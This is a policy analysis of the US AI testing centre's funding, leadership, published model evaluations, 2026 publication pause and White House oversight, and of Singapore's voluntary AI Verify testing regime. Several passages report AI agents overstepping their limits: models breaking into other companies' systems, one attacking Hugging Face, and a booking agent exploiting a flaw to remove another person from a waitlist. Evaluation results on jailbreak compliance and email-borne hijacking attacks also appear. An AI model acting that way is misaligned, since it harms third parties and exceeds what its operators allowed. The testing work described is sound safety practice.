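Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives two reasons for the company's cooperation. The first is the growth argument, that rigorous testing builds trust in AI. The second is that testing for national security dangers needs expertise that only governments have. Companies rarely announce less flattering motives, but the second reason is easy to believe, since Microsoft cannot consult secret intelligence about biological weapons by itself. Microsoft announced a parallel agreement with UK AISI at the same time,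 so Lutnick's choice of name can't fully explain its cooperation.

Evidence from before and after the renaming supports the explanation that companies wanted to avoid binding rules. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in 2024, California was considering a controversial bill on catastrophic AI risks (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, 2024). The governor vetoed the bill a month later. A company could cite voluntary testing as a reason such laws were unnecessary.

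OpenAI later openly linked cooperation with the centre to relief from other rules. In an October 2025 filing described by Axios (2025), it asked the government to encourage more companies to work with the centre by protecting them from liability, including through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

The three companies that signed in May 2026 also faced the prospect of a federal order. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* confirmed that the administration was considering protocols for testing models before release. A draft order gave the government up to 90 days of access before a developer shared a model with other trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days, although some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive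 Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The industry got most of what it wanted, but there is no direct evidence that Google, Microsoft or xAI signed to obtain these terms.

OpenAI's position became harder to describe as avoidance. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asked policymakers to put the centre permanently into law, fund and staff it adequately, and eventually require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before release. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. By September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) was calling on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements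 and promising to support state legislation until Congress acted.

The proposal also had attractions for OpenAI. The centre could not block a release, and federal law would preempt state laws on the same risks. If the centre missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that the requirement would therefore bind only as far as the centre could keep up.

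OpenAI asked for the centre to be better funded. This is some evidence that it wanted competent testing, because a company that wanted an empty testing requirement would do best to leave the centre short of money. OpenAI could also have wanted a quick, predictable federal process instead of several slow state ones. Both motives favour a larger centre, but a company with the second motive wouldn't need the centre to publish unwelcome findings.

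**Federal contracts** have the weakest support of the three explanations. The Pentagon announced its agreements with seven AI companies for work on classified networks the week before the centre announced its own. According to NIST, the centre also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to help evaluate the AI that agencies buy. OpenAI's blueprint would ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. If that became law, every developer that sold to the government would have a commercial reason to welcome testers.

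In May 2026, though, this was mostly a possibility. Anthropic had cooperated with the centre since 2024 but was missing from the Pentagon's announcement because of a dispute over military uses of its models. Giving testers access had not won it that contract. A company hoping for federal business might still have thought it unwise to refuse the Commerce Department.

Fear of coercion may also have motivated developers, but the best-known example came too late to explain the agreements. In June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other developers. The centre's agreements were still legally voluntary, but after June developers knew that the government could seriously harm their business, so a company's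 decision to stay in them is poor evidence that it liked the centre's growth language.

The industry's comments suggest that it also supports the centre because testing is voluntary. When Lutnick renamed the institute, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised the continued emphasis on voluntary testing. In May 2026 Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, supported the centre as a place to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". Both also mentioned innovation or national security. But the centre's lack of power to give orders predates the growth language and could have produced the same goodwill without it.

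### The money behind the name

The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, so its appropriation was the same before and after the renaming. Level funding was a success of sorts for a body that had seemed about to lose much of its staff, even though its budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

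Some estimates put the centre's 2026 funding at $15 million because they include half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. IFP notes that the loan dates from when the centre was still called a safety institute.

The administration's Action Plan gave the centre more to do. IFP estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. Even with the loan, it had less than three-fifths of the $26 million.

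The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 is better evidence for the growth argument. The request was for $27 million, including $16 million to expand testing of frontier models, evaluation of Chinese models and assessment of AI progress at home and abroad. Officials prepared it before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so alarm about those models cannot explain it. An administration that had seemed ready to gut the institute in early 2025 wanted to enlarge it a year later. National competition was clearly part of the reason, but much of the planned work concerned security, so it is hard to credit growth language alone.

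Politicians then used the incidents of summer 2026 to argue for more resources for the centre. At a hearing, Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill to put the centre into law, cited OpenAI's disclosure in July that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, agreed that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". ABC News reported that the centre's allocation had not risen by November.

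The shortage appears to limit what the centre can do with its access. Transformer found that the safety documentation published by OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by the American centre. The centre may have found flaws that the companies kept private, perhaps because the tests were classified. Still, Transformer put UK AISI's staff at more than three times the centre's, and a larger team would probably find more.

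Early access did not give the centre a leading role in government decisions either. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to take the model offline, but Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations had little influence on that decision. The June executive order gave the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models were powerful enough to count as "covered". The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through the head of NIST, and BGR reports that the May draft had left the department out of the consultations.

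Some members of Congress who want to strengthen the centre have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy. According to Transformer, they worry that the Commerce Department's main mission of promoting growth could conflict with the centre's focus on safety. The House bill would require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST.

### Three directors in 2026

The centre also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. The White House forced Burns out after four days. According to a Washington Post report relayed by MeriTalk, it had discovered that Burns used to work for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

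Chris Fall took over that month, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and resigned in July. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head.

Burns's removal suggests that the centre's new justification offers it limited protection. The administration had accepted the centre as an aid to American AI, but still dismissed a qualified director, apparently over a quarrel with one American developer. Such decisions make hiring harder, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the few companies that build them. Kratsios told Congress that the government already had difficulty recruiting them because the private sector pays more.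 In November, Raman was still running both NIST and the centre.

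## What the US testing centre published and whom it answered to

By May 2026 the US centre had agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. It has made only a small part of this work public, and the evaluations it has published since its 2025 renaming have been of Chinese models. In June 2026 White House officials told the centre to pause its public reports, and by the autumn they were planning to move some of its leaders to the White House. Critics of growth language could cite all this to support their view. But the pause came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, and the centre later published more reports.

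### Nine public evaluations

The table lists evaluations that the centre published as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and, from June 2025, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Published | Model | Developer | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | Trial of joint testing with Britain and Singapore |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic (US) | Capabilities, and shortcomings in safeguards |
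| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI (US) | Mostly level with similar models, better at cryptography challenges |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | Best Chinese model at its release, heavily censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | About eight months behind, but often cheaper than a similar US model |
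| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Probably the best open-weight model, with mixed safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Well behind US leaders at hacking, but safeguards did not stop it trying |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

All nine name the developer. The three from 2024 concern American models, and the six published since the renaming concern Chinese ones.

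The American reports varied in how much they revealed. NIST explained that the Llama exercise was meant to teach the three governments how to test together, not to produce new results. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported mostly unremarkable scores. The o1 model solved 45% of the American testers' cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. The Claude report was more critical. US AISI (2024) tested the model's safeguards as well as its capabilities, and the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* interpreted the results as revealing "significant shortcomings". This is the clearest example of the centre publishing an adverse finding about a named American model.

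The reports on Chinese models contain more bad news. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

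Named adverse findings therefore fall mainly on Chinese models, partly because of an explicit instruction. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of frontier Chinese models. It also told the centre to assess American systems, but NIST mentions an instruction to publish the results only for the Chinese models. The instruction isn't binding, but it is closer to a promotional mandate than a change of name is.

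Dependence on developers could produce the same pattern, because American developers could withdraw access to their best models, while anyone can download most of the Chinese models in the table. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's nationality from the effect of needing permission to test it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a small test case, since it is an American model whose weights the centre could download and test without permission. The centre used it for comparison when evaluating DeepSeek but does not appear to have published a separate report on it. A need for permission can't explain the lack of a report. However, the centre still depended on OpenAI for access to models it cared about more, and gpt-oss may have been a low priority because it was less capable than GPT-5.

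Chinese models may also have had weaker safeguards. If so, a neutral tester would have criticised them more, but it would probably also have published evaluations of leading American models. Some of what the centre learned about American models reached the public through their developers instead. OpenAI cited its work with American and British testers on product security and safeguards against biological misuse as examples of "real-world security improvements". Such accounts are useful, but the developer chooses which findings to include.

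### How the centre tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its methods in detail, so it is a good place to look for signs that promotion influenced the testing. The testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own cloud servers. To check that they had set it up correctly, they reproduced two of the developer's published results. They then compared it with other models on tests of hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.

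To combine these tests into one score, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is:

*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The centre then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving it.

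The single score depends on which tests the centre includes, and a tester who wanted American models to win could choose tests that favoured them. For the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, the centre guarded against this by committing to its set of tests in advance. It also used tests that developers could not have seen. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On the centre's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and the centre judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Independent checks like this would be just as valuable for American companies' claims.

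The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to work through the steps of building an exploit and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known hijacking attacks, which hide an attacker's instructions in something like an email, never succeeded against it. Officials who only wanted to make a Chinese product look dangerous would have had little reason to publish the hijacking result.

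The safeguard comparison favours the American models because the centre tested them with their developers' extra filters on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any. This choice is reasonable, since a company running GLM-5.2 on its own computers would use it that way. The centre did not test Z.ai's own online service, which might have had additional protections. It disclosed all this and warned that the service might produce different results.

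British results also support the centre's numbers. The centre judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as a leading American model released in February, a lag of four months. That is within the four-to-seven-month range given in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and British testers had less reason to exaggerate an American lead.

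The GLM-5.2 report contains little promotional language, though it includes Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which have no obvious bearing on safety. In the press release for the 2025 DeepSeek report, by contrast, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Yet in May 2026 the centre reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, a result that did not support the case for buying American. Promotion seems to have affected the choice of subject and the publicity much more than the measurements.

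It may also have affected which results the centre treated as bad news. A model that is worse at hacking is less useful as a product but also less dangerous. On a test of building exploits for the software inside the Chrome browser, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The centre presented this gap as a sign that China was behind, but could equally have presented it as a warning about the American model. However, Mythos Preview had safeguards and a restricted release, while nobody can recall GLM-5.2 once people have downloaded it.

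### The June 2026 pause

In the week after President Trump signed his June executive order on frontier AI, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's report. The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share results within the government.

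Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. Some thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The pause may therefore have been partly about a contest between departments as well as security.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped making reports public. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News stated that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is wrong if taken literally. The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (CAISI, 2026) and of Kimi K3 six days later. Its GLM-5.3 assessment followed on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

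NIST also lists two draft guidance documents that use the administration's new term, "super intelligence". One covers how to measure the extra ability people gain from AI, and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The other covers how to prepare for and respond to incidents during model training and testing.

The Associated Press statement is closer to the truth if it refers to American models. But the centre published its last full evaluation of an American model, the o1 report, nearly 18 months before the pause, so the June instruction can't have caused the gap before it. The instruction may have stopped reports on American models that staff were about to publish, but there is no public evidence of any.

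It is unclear whether officials lifted the pause after a few weeks or never meant it to cover Chinese models. The answer affects how to judge their motives. Security concerns could justify a short halt to all reports while agencies agreed on what was safe to publish. A halt that applied only to American models would look more like an attempt to protect American companies, although weaknesses in unreleased American models may also be the ones that most need to be kept secret.

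### Executive Order 14409 and the hidden framework

The June order, Executive Order 14409, made part of the testing system secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security officials develop a classified test of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified threshold to decide which models are "covered". The government gets early access to covered models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

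Outsiders can see neither the test nor the threshold, so they can't check whether the NSA applied the threshold consistently to competing companies. The Federation is also concerned that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The order gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could be very valuable to a company.

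The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently. These centres already have secure premises and expert staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency and publish criteria for trusted partners.

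Independent assessors could catch technical errors without revealing secrets. They would do less to make the government open with the public, because they would report to the same agencies that now keep the results classified. They also depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, which might make them reluctant to contradict it. Publishing the criteria for partners would be a smaller reform, but outsiders could use them to question a decision.

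On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the voluntary AI safety tests were final, but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Members of Congress criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy that week (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). On 10 September, CBS News (2026) found that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

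The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads.

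The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train a model to do well on them and attackers might learn from them. It seems to have less reason to withhold the rules on who sees the results, how long a review may take or what happens when a model does badly.

### A third name and a new chain of command

By mid-October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is weak evidence of a change in what the centre does, although putting "innovation" ahead of "standards" seems a further step towards promotion. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the whole federal government was replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, which some experts called more aspirational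 than accurate.

The change in supervision mattered more. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already involved in running the centre when he helped order the June pause.

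A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. This has some basis, since the centre's tests reportedly had little influence when the government forced Anthropic to take models offline in June. Officials who work beside the decision-makers might have more influence.

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. An informal arrangement is hard for Congress to oversee, because there may be no written record of who can change or stop a report.

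Critics fear that the centre's findings will be muted and that the White House will politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

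Both sides could be right, because they judge the centre by different measures. Reporting to the White House could help the centre survive and make officials act on its findings, but it could also make the centre less candid in public. The extra money had not arrived by November, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a particular finding.

### Promotion, secrecy and political control

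The aim of promoting American AI best explains why the centre published on Chinese models. The Action Plan directed the centre to do so, and Lutnick used the first report to advertise American AI. Promotion explains the June pause less well. If the pause covered every report, it also stopped those on Chinese models, which had helped the promotional campaign. If it covered only reports on American models, promotion is a more plausible motive.

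**Secrecy for national security** fits the timing of the pause, which came amid growing concern about misuse and as agencies were starting to set up classified tests. But when the American and British institutes published their o1 evaluation in 2024, the British institute withheld its biological findings and still released its results on hacking and software. The centre could have done the same for later American models.

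The reports that appeared after the pause make complete silence harder to justify on security grounds. The instruction came amid concern about models such as Mythos, yet five weeks later the centre published Mythos Preview's hacking score in its report on GLM-5.2. The centre also reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, never refused to help in the exploit-building tests. Attackers could have discovered that themselves, so publishing it did little extra harm. It is not obvious that a short verdict on an American model's safeguards, released after the developer had fixed any serious flaw, would have done more harm. The centre may have withheld even that because some of its tests now take place in classified environments.

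The most direct evidence is for **political control**. White House officials reportedly ordered the pause and planned to supervise three of the centre's leaders, and Cairncross's office refused to release the framework documents. But this doesn't establish the motive, because officials could use control to protect secrets, promote American companies or win an argument with another department. These aims can overlap closely. For example, President Trump's AI czar, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, and his new task is to coordinate efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. However, the three officials from the centre would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, not Clayton.

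None of this is clear evidence of industry capture. Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that developers deliberately brought about the pause, and none is public. OpenAI had asked for a stronger centre the week before, and its proposal would have required developers to publish the centre's findings. Other companies might have lobbied privately for silence, and the withheld documents might show whether they did.

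The pause also makes the centre's staff harder to judge. Testers who fear losing access may suppress a bad finding without being ordered to, but once superiors have told them not to publish, we can't tell from their silence whether they would have published. The 17 months between the o1 report and the pause would be better evidence, since no order against publishing is known from that period. Even then, timidity is only one possible explanation for silence, because the centre lost experienced people in 2025 and renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on terms that NIST has not explained, which might include limits on publication.

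## Singapore's IMDA and AI Verify

Singapore combines promotion and oversight in one agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA has a legal duty to develop the country's technology and media industries, regulates parts of them, and produces the government's main tools for testing AI. Companies from many countries have used the tools, but use is voluntary and companies mostly keep the results private. IMDA is much tougher on social media, where it has publicly criticised named companies and threatened a fine. Its duty to promote industry therefore can't fully explain why it is gentler on AI.

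### Two duties in one statute

IMDA dates from 2016, when Singapore merged its telecoms and media authorities. In *Opening Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How for the Second Reading*, Tan (2026), a senior minister of state, called it the "single regulator and industry developer" for both sectors. The first function in its founding law is to promote the "efficiency, competitiveness (including internationally) and development" of Singapore's information, communications and media industry, according to Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016*. Regulating telecoms and media services comes further down the list, as does promoting self-regulation "where suitable".

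IMDA's statutory duty is a promotional mandate, stronger than the British Financial Services Authority's duty to consider competitiveness. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Commission's mandate. The British and American governments can drop the growth language they attached to their testing bodies, but Singapore's Parliament would have to amend the Act to end IMDA's duty.

IMDA has always had both duties, so nobody can compare its record with a period when it had only one. The self-regulation clause complicates matters further, because when IMDA offers companies a checklist instead of a rule, it may be doing one of the jobs Parliament gave it.

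A quarrel with one AI developer would hardly threaten IMDA's survival, because it is a permanent statutory body with a great deal of work besides AI. The US Office of Thrift Supervision had much more to lose from a quarrel with Washington Mutual.

### What a company does with AI Verify

AI Verify is a testing framework with accompanying software. IMDA developed it in consultation with companies including Google, Microsoft, the bank DBS and Singapore Airlines, and released it for an international pilot in May 2022, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*.

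A company starts with 11 principles, such as transparency, fairness and robustness. Each principle has a checklist, and the checklists contain 85 criteria in total, according to AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify testing framework* explains that each item gives a desired outcome, the steps needed to achieve it and the evidence that would confirm those steps were taken. The company records whether it has completed each step and adds detail where necessary.

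Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Under the transparency principle, the outcome might be that applicants know a computer program will assess them. The process might be to put a notice on the application form, and the form would be the evidence.

The bank can then load the model and some data into the software for technical tests. Fairness tests measure differences in how the model treats groups of people, explainability tests identify the inputs that most influence its predictions, and robustness tests check for errors when the inputs are distorted. The standard report includes technical tests for only these three principles. It relies on the process checks for the other eight, and these can be the company's own account of what it does.

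The software then produces a summary report. The company can use it to find gaps in its own practices or show it to customers as evidence of responsible AI. Only an unmodified report counts as an AI Verify report, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*. A company therefore can't edit out a bad result and still call it an AI Verify report, but it can keep the whole report private.

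AI Verify has no pass mark. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023) states that the toolkit "does not define ethical standards". This is arguably reasonable, since an error rate that is harmless in a film recommendation could be disastrous in a hospital. But a bank using the toolkit has to decide for itself how much unfairness to accept, and few of its customers could tell from the report whether it had decided well.

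### Tools for language models and agents

The 2023 toolkit could not test large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but Project Moonshot could. According to AI Verify Foundation (2024), the tools for these models benchmark their safety and capability, attack them automatically to provoke unintended answers, and produce a standardised report.

IMDA also wrote a voluntary starter kit for companies that build products on language models. It explains step by step how to test for four common problems: made-up facts, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards.

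In January 2026 Singapore issued a governance framework for AI agents. It involves limiting what an agent may do, keeping people accountable at critical points, applying technical controls and training users, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026). IMDA updated the framework in May with contributions from more than 50 organisations, including Google, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business, as Tech Edition's *Singapore expands AI deployment efforts with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and industry partners* reports. That month the government and Google also published the results of a joint trial of agents. The trial found strong potential for automation but also risks in oversight, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026).

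A starter kit for testing agents followed on 14 October. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the kit checks both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including which tools it used, what information it saw and whether it respected its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class but found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who looked only at the final booking could easily have missed what the agent had done.

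Ng still described the kit and two related measures in terms of growth after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. "Ultimately, the objective is to help organisations adopt AI with greater confidence," he said, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

### Thirty applications and no published failures

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, develops the tools with outside programmers and companies. In February 2025 it and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* justifies this approach on the grounds that most AI testing examines the underlying models, but a bank or hospital needs to know whether the finished product works. The pilot also required an outside firm to do the testing, which partly answers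 the objection to self-assessment.

The organisations and testers came from Singapore and eight other places. Their products included an airport assistant, a tool for investigating money laundering and one that summarised medical reports. Twelve of the 17 products were for internal users, and in 12 cases a person remained involved in the process.

The pilot produced useful advice about testing methods. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for unsafe content in products for the public, and usually had to create test data for each use. They often asked another language model to grade the answers. This is cheap and fast, but AI Verify Foundation recommends careful design and comparison with human judgements. One person quoted in *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, on the website of Singapore's investment promotion agency, EDB,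 said the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust".

The Foundation's summary of the pilot does not give failure rates or name any product that did badly. The pilot's successor, a continuing programme called the sandbox, has rules that make such findings unlikely to be published. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, test results stay confidential to the tester and the company whose product it tests. IMDA and other regulators don't receive them unless one of the participants requests it. Companies must publish "limited details (not actual test results)", such as the test design and the difficulties they met.

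By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total seems to combine the 17 from the pilot with 13 newer ones. The newer ones include a chatbot that advises junior doctors at Changi General Hospital on treatment and doses, and MangaChat, a chatbot that offers children emotional support. The rules require a published account of how MangaChat was tested, but parents have no right to know how well it performed.

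Participants produce a case study whether their product does well or badly. A buyer can therefore infer from a case study's existence that the company was willing to be tested, which is worth something, but can infer very little about the result. Unlike the strict and lenient testers compared earlier, the sandbox neither decides which models pass nor certifies any.

Confidentiality makes a company more likely to bring a troublesome product to testers and to be frank about its faults. American aviation law similarly protects safety information that companies volunteer, but there the regulator receives the information and can act on it. In Singapore, a tester could find the same serious fault in three hospitals' chatbots, and IMDA might learn of it only if the participants decided to share the results.

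### Accrediting the testers

The Foundation's newest programme accredits testing firms. On 14 October 2026 the Foundation accredited the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. At least four of them had already tested products in the sandbox. The Foundation checks a firm's technical competence, finances and capacity, and accreditation lasts a year.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of any AI system a firm has tested. It also lists "a commitment of business activity in Singapore" among the criteria. This commitment helps the local economy but is unrelated to a firm's ability to find faults in a chatbot. It is one of the few written examples of the effect of IMDA's promotional duty. The sandbox similarly includes testing in Singapore among the criteria for a planned subsidy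 towards testers' fees.

Accreditation should help buyers avoid incompetent testers. It does less to prevent leniency, because the company whose product is being tested still chooses the tester and negotiates the fee. A company in Singapore can hire a more lenient firm next time, much as an American bank can change its charter to get a more lenient regulator. The Foundation could counter this by comparing testing firms' findings when they apply to renew their accreditation, but it would need to see results that the sandbox now keeps confidential.

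### The Singapore AI Safety Institute

The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a separate body based at Nanyang Technological University, tests and evaluates the underlying models for safety risks. Broadly, the institute works on models and methods, IMDA and its Foundation write guidance for companies, and private firms test the finished products. These roles overlap. For example, IMDA consulted the institute and more than 20 companies and testers when it wrote the starter kit for agents.

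Basing this work at a university makes sense because it puts some distance between the researchers and IMDA's duty to the industry. That distance is limited, however, because Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for IMDA, counts the institute among the government's measures for building trust in AI.

There is little evidence on how early the Singapore AI Safety Institute gets access to new models. The institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a joint test of Llama 3.1 with the American and British institutes, but the test required no special access because anyone could download the model.

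In May 2026 Louis Chua, an opposition MP, asked whether the government had access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Workers' Party's *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions* (2026) shows that Teo referred him to a reply she had given the day before on AI and cybersecurity in general. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reports that IMDA and Microsoft announced a partnership on frontier AI safety in June. The partnership matters for the access measure only to the extent that it lets Singapore's testers examine models before release.

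Singapore has better access to finished products than UK AISI. Its sandbox has covered systems used in hospitals, banks and recruitment companies, which are outside UK AISI's main focus on security dangers. But participation is voluntary, and a company that suspects its product is dangerous has the least reason to volunteer.

### The same authority with binding powers

IMDA's treatment of social media is a useful comparison because its promotional duty is the same but its powers are different. A binding code requires Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and HardwareZone (a Singaporean forum) to limit users' exposure to harmful content. IMDA's *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025* assesses each service by name. IMDA has also sent letters of caution to X and TikTok for failing to detect and remove child sexual abuse and terrorism content, and put both under closer supervision. If they don't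 improve, it could fine them up to S$1 million, according to Singapore Law Watch's *TikTok, X warned by IMDA*.

| | Social media | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | Binding code since 2023 | Voluntary frameworks and starter kits |
| Who assesses | IMDA | The company, or a tester it chooses |
| Who learns the results | The public | The company and its tester |
| Penalty for ignoring the standard | Fine of up to S$1 million | None |

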